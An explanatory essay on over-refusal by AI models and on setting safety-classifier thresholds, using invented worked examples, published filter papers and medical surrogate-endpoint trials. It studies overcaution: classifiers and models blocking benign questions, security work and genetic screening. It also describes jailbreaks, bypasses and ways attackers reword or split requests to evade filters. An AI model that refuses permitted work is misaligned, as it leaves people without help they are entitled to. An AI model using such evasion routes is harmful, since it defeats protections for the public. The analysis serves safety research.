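# Over-tightened AI refusals and safety-classifier thresholds: how they cause harm, how it is detected and how thresholds are revised

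## How refusals and safety classifiers are measured

Chatbots built on large language models will answer questions on almost any subject, and a few users want help with malware, weapons or other serious harm. AI developers limit this misuse mainly by training the model to decline dangerous requests and by adding safety classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that score a request or an answer for danger and can trigger a block. Either safeguard can let a dangerous request through or turn away one that deserved an answer. The second error is called over-refusal.

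Strictly speaking, a refusal comes from the model itself, which learned in training to decline some requests. Company documents often also use the word for a classifier's block. The distinction matters because developers measure the two with different tools.

### One request through the layers

When a nurse asks a chatbot how a particular toxin stops the heart, the response may already depend on her account. Under trusted access, a developer loosens its filters for users whose identity or work it has verified. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, offers approved security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers" on Claude models.

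If the nurse has no such status, an input classifier scores her question. The model then begins to write, and may itself decline. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the early-2026 coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives credential theft as an example of what the company trains the model to refuse. As the answer appears, an output classifier scores it piece by piece. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes real-time input and output classifiers as part of the company's generally released models.

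An answer can look innocent without its question, so some filters score the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one such system at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in enough detail to follow an exchange through it. The first stage is a probe, a very cheap classifier that takes numbers the model has already computed internally and combines them into a weighted sum. The probe runs on everything. If its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes on to a second classifier, itself a small language model, and the system combines the two:

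$$z_{final} = 0.55 \cdot z_{probe} + 0.45 \cdot z_{classifier}$$

Each *z* is a raw score that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm. When the combined score passes the final threshold, the system blocks.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system logs its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for blocking. About one in 110 escalated exchanges would therefore have been blocked, so counting the probe's flags as blocks would overstate the block rate about a hundredfold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, describes a cascade with two thresholds instead of one. The system uses more computing on second opinions when more traffic scores between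 the two thresholds.

When a classifier blocks a user's question, the system may pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. OpenAI, for example, rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, says that a classifier can stop a response before any output or partway through, and that some categories of request have no recommended fallback, so those requests stay blocked. The developer may also search past traffic later for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists this as a layer of protection alongside training and classifiers.

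When a classifier blocks a request on Anthropic's API, the response includes a machine-readable code, usually naming a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio", so anyone with the logs can count the blocks. A trained refusal is ordinary prose, so a person or another model has to read it before it can be counted. Graders also make mistakes. When OpenAI staff manually reviewed GPT-5.2's apparent failures on a self-harm image test, they traced some of them to the grader.

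Measuring different layers of the same product can also give opposite results. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by the model itself in the areas its usage policy covers. Anthropic also said at launch that the classifiers around the model were diverting most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker one.

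### Scores, thresholds and the four possible results

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system intervenes when the score is above a threshold. "Tightening" a filter means lowering its threshold so that it blocks more exchanges.

A safety classifier's score measures how closely text resembles patterns in the training data, not what the user intends. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of software, can set off filters meant for weapons requests because encoded text looks like an attempt to disguise such a request.

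Any request is either harmful or benign, and the system either blocks it or answers it. That gives four possible results. The counts here are invented, for a filter that handles one million requests:

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 (caught) | 500 (false positives) | 680 |
| Answered | 20 (missed) | 999,300 (rightly answered) | 999,320 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

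The *catch rate* is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, 180 of 200, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign requests that it blocks, 500 of 999,800, or 0.05%. The *base rate* is the share of all requests that are harmful, 200 of 1,000,000, or 0.02%. *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, 180 of 680, or about 26%. Nearly three quarters of the requests this filter blocks are benign, even though it blocks only one benign request in two thousand.

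A catch rate can describe one layer of defence or all layers combined. Anthropic reported that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, and described this as blocking 95% of attacks. The 95% is a share of the attacks that got past the model's training, which alone stopped 14% of all attacks.

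### Proxies, error rates and outcomes

The operator of a live service sees only the right-hand column of that table, 680 requests blocked and 999,320 answered, and does not know which requests were harmful. Developers therefore rely on proxies, quantities that are easy to measure and stand in for what they care about.

The most common proxies come from test sets. A developer runs a list of harmful prompts and records how often the model responds safely, then runs a list of benign prompts and records how often it declines. Anthropic reported both rates for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and in September OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both. Reporting both rates is better than reporting either alone, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts. But the results apply only to the prompts tested. OpenAI acknowledged that its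 GPT-5.2 tests against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) "overrepresent robustness" because the company can only test attacks it knows about.

Another proxy is the share of live traffic that the filter blocks. Cunningham and colleagues use it as their main evidence of a low false positive rate, and there is a sound reason for doing so. Write *s* for the share of traffic blocked, *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

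$$s = c \cdot b + f \cdot (1 - b)$$

When harmful requests are rare, *b* is close to zero and *f* cannot be much larger than *s*, so the block share works as a ceiling on the average false positive rate. In the invented example, *s* is 0.068% and *f* is 0.05%. The block share is less useful for tracking change over time, because *s* could rise because the filter got worse or because there were more attacks.

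Measuring error rates requires someone to label requests as harmful or benign, and people can disagree about the labels. Anthropic published four classes of request for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. It meant to block everything in the "prohibited" class, such as ransomware, and in the "high-risk dual use" class, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). It expected to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, but still blocked a large fraction of them as a safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It did not mean to block "benign" work such as debugging or incident response.

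A published false positive rate means little unless the reader knows whose list was used to decide what counts as a false positive. Suppose a hospital hires a tester to probe its own network, and the filter blocks her. The filter worked as intended according to Anthropic's list, but she and the hospital would call the block a false positive.

Outcomes, meaning what happened to people and systems, are a further step away. They include whether an attack took place and whether a patient got a usable answer. If the filter diverts the nurse's question about the toxin, she may get a good reply from the fallback model, look it up in a handbook, or give up. The false positive count is the same in all three cases.

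The harm from a miss can also vary, even when the model's behaviour and the filter's error are identical. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have given an attacker something valuable. The same jailbreak today gives the attacker nothing new, since every scanner detects the flaw.

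Most published figures on these systems do not measure outcomes. A shadow deployment has no outcomes to measure because it blocks nobody. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks in the company's own testing. That figure does not measure how many people ended up with better medical information, which is probably much harder to determine.

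### What over-tightening means

Over-tightening, or overshoot, occurs when a developer lowers a filter's threshold past the point where the added harm exceeds the harm averted, while the proxy still improves. This comparison covers only the *marginal blocks*, the requests that the filter blocks at the new threshold but would have allowed at the old one. If each kind of error is assigned an amount of harm, the break-even point can be calculated.

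If the operator of the invented filter lowers its threshold, it might catch 185 harmful requests instead of 180 and block 2,500 benign ones instead of 500. The catch rate, which serves as the proxy, would improve from 90% to 92.5%, but these counts aren't enough to determine whether the filter is over-tight. Blocking 2,000 more benign requests may be justified if the five extra catches were serious attempts to build a pandemic pathogen. It would be hard to justify if they were requests for the text of a phishing email, which many other tools would write. The answer also depends on who made the 2,000 benign requests.

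A high block rate alone does not prove that a filter is too strict. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowing that many more harmless requests would trigger it. A deliberately chosen margin can still be too large, and one that made sense at launch can stop making sense once weaker tools catch up. A low block rate does not show that a filter is well set either, since 0.05% of traffic could include requests from the people who most needed an answer.

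One absurd block shows that a filter made a mistake, but not how often it makes them. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. Within days the same question got a normal reply. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, a million benign requests yield 500 wrongful blocks, some of which will look absurd.

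An absurd block may also point to a fault in the classifier rather than the threshold. If the classifier gives a harmless question a very high score, loosening the threshold a little will not unblock it, and the classifier needs retraining.

### Rates per request, session, user and topic

Two people can quote wildly different block rates for one filter and both be right, because they are dividing by different things. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, independently and at random. The chance of at least one wrongful block in *n* requests is then

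$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^n$$

which comes to about 1% for a session of 20 requests and about 39% for someone who sends a thousand. Real blocks are not random, though. They cluster by subject, so most users never meet one and a few meet them all day.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, even though most biology and chemistry requests triggered a fallback. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unaffiliated test, put 120 exam questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 in high-school biology but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

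The 36% block rate depends largely on the mix of subjects tested. The same results would have given 71% if the tester had used only high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. The samples are also small, and zero blocks in 45 is still compatible with a true rate of around 6%. The results also date quickly because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* therefore calls any score taken with the classifiers switched on "a moving target".

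When safety checks act on whole accounts, the share of traffic affected can understate the effect on individual users. OpenAI expected its GPT-5.3-Codex measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but the checks at that stage worked largely on whole accounts, and affected users could regain access to the model by joining the trusted access programme. That small portion could include most of the requests a few security researchers made in a working day. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

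On Anthropic's API, after a conversation has fallen back to a weaker model, later requests that allow fallback can go straight to that model for about an hour. No classifier declines these requests, so a count of declines excludes them, even though the user still doesn't get the model she requested.

A threshold's calibration holds only for the pool of requests used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two of their systems to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one blocked 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Their probe, tuned to the same 0.1%, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* addresses this problem by using separate false positive rates for short prompts that tend to trigger filters needlessly, "hard negatives" (benign prompts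 that are difficult to tell from harmful ones) and random long-context traffic. It also uses a separate miss rate for attacks spread over several turns.

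## Choosing a threshold: costs, base rates and the safety margin

A developer who tightens a filter accepts blocking more benign requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Every threshold therefore implies an exchange rate, which is the number of benign requests the developer is willing to block to stop one more harmful one. Developers rarely publish this number, but it can be worked out with a little algebra.

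### The cost rule

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Write $C_{fp}$ for the cost of blocking a benign request (a false positive) and $C_{fn}$ for the cost of answering a harmful one (a miss, or false negative). If the system blocks, it has made a mistake only if the request was benign, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p) \cdot C_{fp}$. If it answers, the expected cost is $p \cdot C_{fn}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

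$$(1-p) \cdot C_{fp} < p \cdot C_{fn}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for setting the threshold of any yes-or-no classifier based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a benign one, the system should block requests that have more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should block above 1%, even though 99 of every 100 requests exactly at that threshold are benign.

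Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the whole sum if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. This suggests that a developer should set separate thresholds for phishing emails and for pathogens.

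The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how harmful each kind of error is assumed to be. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at his threshold are 80 to 20. By the same reasoning, setting a filter to block everything with an estimated chance of harm above 0.1% means treating one miss as equal to 999 wrongful blocks, whether or not anyone at the company chose that ratio.

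Each cost is the difference in outcome between blocking a request and answering it. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding the same amount to the costs of blocking and answering one type of request doesn't change the decision. So $C_{fp}$ is small if the fallback model would have given the user a good answer, and $C_{fn}$ is small if the attacker could have got the same help from another tool. $C_{fn}$ is an average over many harmful requests, most of which probably come to nothing. If one answered request in a thousand leads to an attack as bad as ten million wrongful blocks and the rest do no harm, $C_{fn}$ is equal to 10,000 wrongful blocks.

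### Calibration

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A classifier is *calibrated* if about 20% of the requests it scores at 20% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for other scores. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and older type, tends to give scores far too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking examples in roughly the right order. A developer with a classifier like that can instead try a range of thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Ling and Sheng point out that this method needs only an accurate ranking.

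Labelled examples can mislead too, because a training set may contain a far larger share of harmful requests than live traffic does. Elkan derived the correction for a change of base rate. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a request is harmful divided by the chance that it isn't:

$$\text{live odds} = \text{training odds} \times \frac{b_{live} / (1 - b_{live})}{b_{train} / (1 - b_{train})}$$

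Here *b* is the base rate in each setting. Suppose half the training requests were harmful, but only one live request in 10,000 is. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a training request is harmful. For a live request, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. A live request would have to score 99.99% to be as likely harmful as benign.

The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in both places and are only rarer in one. Attackers break that assumption by rewriting their requests until the score drops. A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary traffic can therefore score requests far too low when they come from the few people it is meant to stop.

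### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer can choose among three thresholds, from loosest (A) to tightest (C).

| Threshold | Catch rate | Harmful requests missed | False positive rate | Benign requests blocked | Extra benign blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 11 |
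| B | 97% | 3 | 1% | about 10,000 | 1,286 |
| C | 98% | 2 | 5% | about 50,000 | 40,000 |

The last column compares each threshold with the next looser one (for A, with having no filter). Moving from A to B stops 7 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more benign ones, or about 1,286 for each extra harmful request stopped. B is therefore better than A only if a missed harmful request is more than 1,286 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Moving from B to C stops 1 more harmful request and blocks about 40,000 more benign ones, so a miss would have to be more than 40,000 times as harmful. If a miss is actually 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the developer should choose A.

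The choice between thresholds depends on the requests that only the tighter one blocks, and averages hide these. Threshold C blocks an average of about 510 benign requests for every harmful one it catches, while B blocks 1,286 for each additional harmful one. C's average looks better, but B would have caught nearly all the same harmful requests. A developer can try to estimate from live data what share of the additional blocks were harmful.

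If the average wrongful block takes its user five minutes of rephrasing, tightening the threshold from A to B uses about 107 hours of other users' time per extra catch, and tightening it from B to C uses more than 3,300. That average could be far too low for the people whom the tighter threshold newly blocks.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, moving from A to B would block about 130 more benign requests for each extra harmful one caught. If 10 were harmful, it would block about 13,000 more. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the base rate of a rare class has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing it. A developer whose estimate of the base rate is ten times too high will therefore tighten the threshold as if each miss were ten times as harmful as it is. Nobody observes the base rate directly, so errors of that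 size are quite possible.

### How developers choose in practice

Published accounts of choosing a threshold rarely start from the harm done by each kind of error. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's first generation of weapons filters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started by setting limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and, of those within the limits, kept the one that caught the largest share of a set of jailbreaks. The limits included a rise of at most half a percentage point in the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and a rate of at most 5% on single-turn ones.

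This method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to put a number on the harm of a bioweapon. The limit still implies one, though. A developer who sets the limit at 5% has accepted however many extra benign blocks are needed to make the last few catches, and with a curve like the invented one above, the last catch can require an enormous number.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chose thresholds for a filter against cyberattacks by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. False positives on benign security questions had a weight of 2 in the overall test score but did not affect the thresholds, because the data used to set them contained no such questions.

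At first sight Google seems to care ten times as much about annoying users as about stopping attacks. But the weights apply to rates, and there are far more benign requests than harmful ones. If *b* is the base rate, the implied ratio of costs for single requests is

$$\frac{C_{fn}}{C_{fp}} = \frac{5}{50} \cdot \frac{1-b}{b}$$

With one harmful request in 10,000, as in the invented example, that comes to about 1,000 wrongful blocks per miss.

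The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which would put the ratio at about 200, but raised the weight after finding that too many attacks got through. With the higher weight, the miss rate on short attack prompts fell from 16.7% to 8.6% for the probe that the team selected for further experiments. Wrongful blocks rose from 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary prompts and from 2.0% to 6.7% of benign security questions. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on the base rate, which the paper describes only as very low.

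### The safety margin

Some of the benign requests that a low threshold blocks fall within a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic says the margin means a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Its biology classifier for Fable 5 also had a margin, which the company later narrowed.

Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request show where the margin falls.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
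|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
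| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The categories are a rough ranking by cost ratio. Defenders regularly do some of the prohibited activities, such as checking whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic still blocks help with them because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. In the cost rule, this means $C_{fn}$ is high and $C_{fp}$ is fairly low.

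Anthropic applies the reasoning of its Log4Shell example to vulnerability finding in general. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find. If many models can find a flaw, it wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can fix it. This is sensible but hard to implement, because neither the user nor a classifier that reads the request can predict which flaws a code review will find.

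Developers may use a safety margin for two reasons. The first is that a miss may do great harm. In that case the cost rule already recommends a low threshold, and what users see as a margin is just that threshold. The second is that the classifier's scores may be wrong, so a developer sets the threshold lower than the rule recommends in case a dangerous request has scored too low. A developer who raises $C_{fn}$ because it doesn't trust its classifier, and then adds a margin for the same reason, counts the same uncertainty twice.

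Anthropic also argues that the margin weakens jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour may well be harmless. Suppose a disguise makes any request look ten times less likely to be harmful. If the threshold is 1%, a request that would have scored 5% now scores 0.5% and gets through. If the threshold is 0.1%, the filter still blocks it. The disguise then helps only requests that would have scored below 1% without it, and nearly all of those are benign.

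Anthropic's main evidence is a bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the margin, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. This account deserves some caution because Anthropic was judging its own product while the US government had restricted access to it, and it covers only one case. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat the margin along with the other safeguards. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

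### The case for erring wide

The best argument for a wide safety margin is that wrongly blocking a request does less harm than wrongly allowing a dangerous one, and the harm is easier to reverse. A blocked user can usually rephrase, accept the fallback model's answer or go elsewhere, and the developer can loosen the filter the next week. No one can recall a pathogen that a model has helped someone release. If a developer doesn't yet know what a new model could help malicious users do, it makes sense to start with a strict threshold and loosen it as evidence comes in, because starting loose risks discovering the danger only after a disaster.

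Uncertainty about how harmful a miss is also favours a stricter threshold. Suppose the developer in the invented example thinks a miss is as harmful as about 1,000 wrongful blocks, which favours threshold A, but admits some chance that the true figure is 100,000. The cost rule uses the average of the two figures, weighted by their probabilities. A 0.3% chance of the higher figure is therefore enough to make B the better choice, even though the developer is almost certain of the figure that favours A. A chance of about 39% makes C the best.

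The alternative to a strict filter may also be no release at all. As Understanding AI explains, Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public. If the realistic choice was between a strictly filtered Fable 5 and no release, most of the wrongful blocks did users little harm compared with never having the model. This supports having a strict filter but doesn't establish how strict it should be, because Anthropic might also have released the model with a somewhat looser one.

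I find the general argument convincing for B and much less so for C. Its weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. If the bad case counts as 100 million wrongful blocks instead of 100,000, a 0.04% chance of it is enough to justify C. The decision then rests on a tiny probability that nobody can measure, and a slightly bigger disaster would justify blocking nearly everything. A developer who wants to use the argument honestly has to say what the disaster is and how an answer from this model, rather than from another source, would contribute to it. That is possible for some weapons requests but hard for requests to scan a public website.

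Some wrongful blocks are irreversible as well. A hospital's security team in the middle of a ransomware attack can't wait for next week's adjustment.

The value of catching the last few harmful requests also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues sketch a simple model of a scientific process with many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate achieved by their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is then about 0.6%. If that model is right, even a filter that misses many harmful requests stops most long projects, and catching another percentage point of them adds little. But the model assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would get through every step by the same route, which is why Anthropic's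 weapons research concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Other attackers need only one answer, for example to find a single software flaw.

### What a better classifier changes

The discussion so far assumes a fixed classifier. Tightening its threshold to reduce misses always increases wrongful blocks, but a better classifier can reduce both.

Anthropic's first generation of classifiers is the clearest example. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested in a bug-bounty programme refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too high for a commercial chatbot. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, and none got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The researchers then added many more harmless topics to the training data, varied the examples more and reset the thresholds. An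 improved system covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, and attacks sampled from the programme succeeded less often against it than against the prototype. However, the participants had aimed those attacks at the prototype, which may partly explain the lower success rate.

A further version, aimed only at chemical weapons, cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. According to the paper, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

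In their 2026 paper on the successor, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own version of the previous generation. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic blocked |
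|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Computing cost fell sharply, and nothing in the paper gives reason to doubt this. According to Anthropic's summary, the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The other gains are less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. They had set that version's threshold to block 0.1% of WildChat, a far stricter limit than those used in 2025, so much of the 87% drop probably comes from where the thresholds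 were set rather than from a better classifier.

The vulnerability rates come from very few events. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. With only one finding, the final system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to above the previous generation's. These rates also aren't catch rates, so they can't be used to fill in a table like the invented one above.

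Models can differ just as much in their trained refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to engage with genetic sequences they were asked to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, but the difference on benign sequences is far outside it. At the base rate in the invented example, choosing Sonnet's behaviour over Opus's would mean refusing about 48,000 extra benign requests for each extra harmful one. A developer in that position would gain much more from finding out why Opus is better at telling the two apart than from arguing about the threshold.

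Cybersecurity will probably benefit less from better classifiers than weapons chemistry has. The Google team's selected probe still missed 8.6% of short attack prompts while blocking 6.7% of benign security questions, and the team attributes some of the difficulty to the similarity between attack and defence. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful use in its high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. If a penetration tester and an attacker send the same prompt, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

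## Why a better score can mean more harm

Doctors often can't wait years to learn whether a treatment saves lives, so they track a measurement that predicts survival, called a surrogate endpoint. It serves the same purpose in a trial as a proxy does in a filter test. In two large trials that compared surrogates with deaths, the surrogate improved while more patients died.

### Two trials that counted deaths

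Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. The researchers checked that a drug could suppress each patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to a drug or a placebo, so the proxy, extra beats, responded to treatment in everyone they compared.

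According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched only for those would not have detected the harm.

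The second trial, Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD), used HbA1c as its proxy. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The trial enrolled 10,251 people with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. According to MDedge's *ACCORD Mined for Clues About Cardiovascular Deaths*, 5,128 of them aimed for an HbA1c below 6% and the rest for 7% to 7.9%.

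HbA1c in the intensive group fell from 8.3% to 6.4%, according to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*. But 257 patients in that group died, compared with 203 in the other group. The organisers stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, two years early.

ACCORD is weaker evidence than CAST. The death rate in ACCORD was 22% higher under intensive treatment, but the plausible range ran from 1% to 46%. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* describes two similar trials, ADVANCE and VADT. Neither found a significant benefit for heart disease, and the rise in deaths in VADT was small enough to be due to chance. Lowering blood sugar did reduce damage to small blood vessels in all three trials.

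Low blood sugar may not have caused the extra deaths in ACCORD. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) found that within the intensive group, patients with a lower average HbA1c were less likely to die. The extra risk appeared only among patients whose average stayed above 7% despite the treatment. In another reanalysis, patients whose HbA1c was unusually high for their blood sugar had a 41% higher death rate under intensive treatment, while the other patients had no such increase and had fewer heart attacks and strokes.

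Researchers did these analyses after the trial had ended, which makes them less reliable than the main result, but they suggest a problem that filters could share. If a measure is accurate on average but consistently too high for one group, a rule based on it will treat that group most aggressively. Filters may well score security professionals too high, because their everyday vocabulary resembles an attacker's.

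### What a trustworthy proxy would need

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for trusting a surrogate. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the outcome that matters. *S* has to predict *T*, and it also has to satisfy

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once a doctor knows the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient had should not help her predict the outcome any better. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome then passes through the surrogate. The CAST drugs fail this test because they affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

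When the condition fails, statisticians sometimes see the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values do better, yet the treatment makes patients worse off. This can happen when the treatment has a harmful side effect, when the surrogate and the outcome only share a cause, or when the treatment improves the surrogate in the people whose outcomes depend on it least.

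A filter's catch rate can rise even as it lets through more of the most dangerous requests. In an invented example, a service receives 900 harmful requests from idle users and 100 from people who could carry out an attack. The old filter blocks 810 of the idle requests and 80 of the serious ones. After the developer retrains it on many crude prompts, it blocks 880 idle requests and 60 serious ones. The catch rate has risen from 89% to 94%, but the number of serious requests that get an answer has doubled from 20 to 40.

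The catch rate fails Prentice's test even without such a reversal. Two developers can raise it from 90% to 95%, one by building a better classifier and the other by lowering the threshold. The second may block thousands more benign requests, so the method matters as well as the catch rate. Adding the false positive rate helps, but neither rate shows who was blocked or what they did next.

### From a blocked request to a harm averted

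A block prevents harm only if the request was part of a harmful attempt, the person gave up because of the block, and the attempt would otherwise have succeeded. If *n* is the number of blocked requests, the expected number of harms averted is

$$n \cdot p \cdot a \cdot h$$

where *p* is the precision, *a* is the share of blocked attackers who give up, and *h* is the share of abandoned attempts that would have done harm. For simplicity this treats each harmful request as a separate attempt.

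In the first section's invented example, lowering the filter's threshold blocked 2,000 more benign requests and caught 5 more harmful ones, or 400 benign requests blocked per extra catch. If 30% of the blocked attackers give up and 1% of the abandoned attempts would have succeeded, the change averts 5 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.015 harms. The operator therefore blocks about 133,000 benign requests for each harm averted.

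Each step can fail. The person who asked about nerve agents may have been a novelist, or a researcher checking whether the filter works. A blocked attacker can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or try another company's model. The least committed people are probably the first to give up, so *a* is likely to be lowest for the attackers who matter most. Many people who do give up would have failed anyway because they lacked money, skill or a laboratory.

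The formula can also undercount a filter's benefits. Some attackers never send a request because they expect a block. Repeated blocks can help the developer find and ban an account, and an attacker who moves to a weaker tool may do less damage with it. A developer who wants to defend a strict filter should look for evidence of these effects, because the catch rate doesn't include them.

### Four ways a proxy fails

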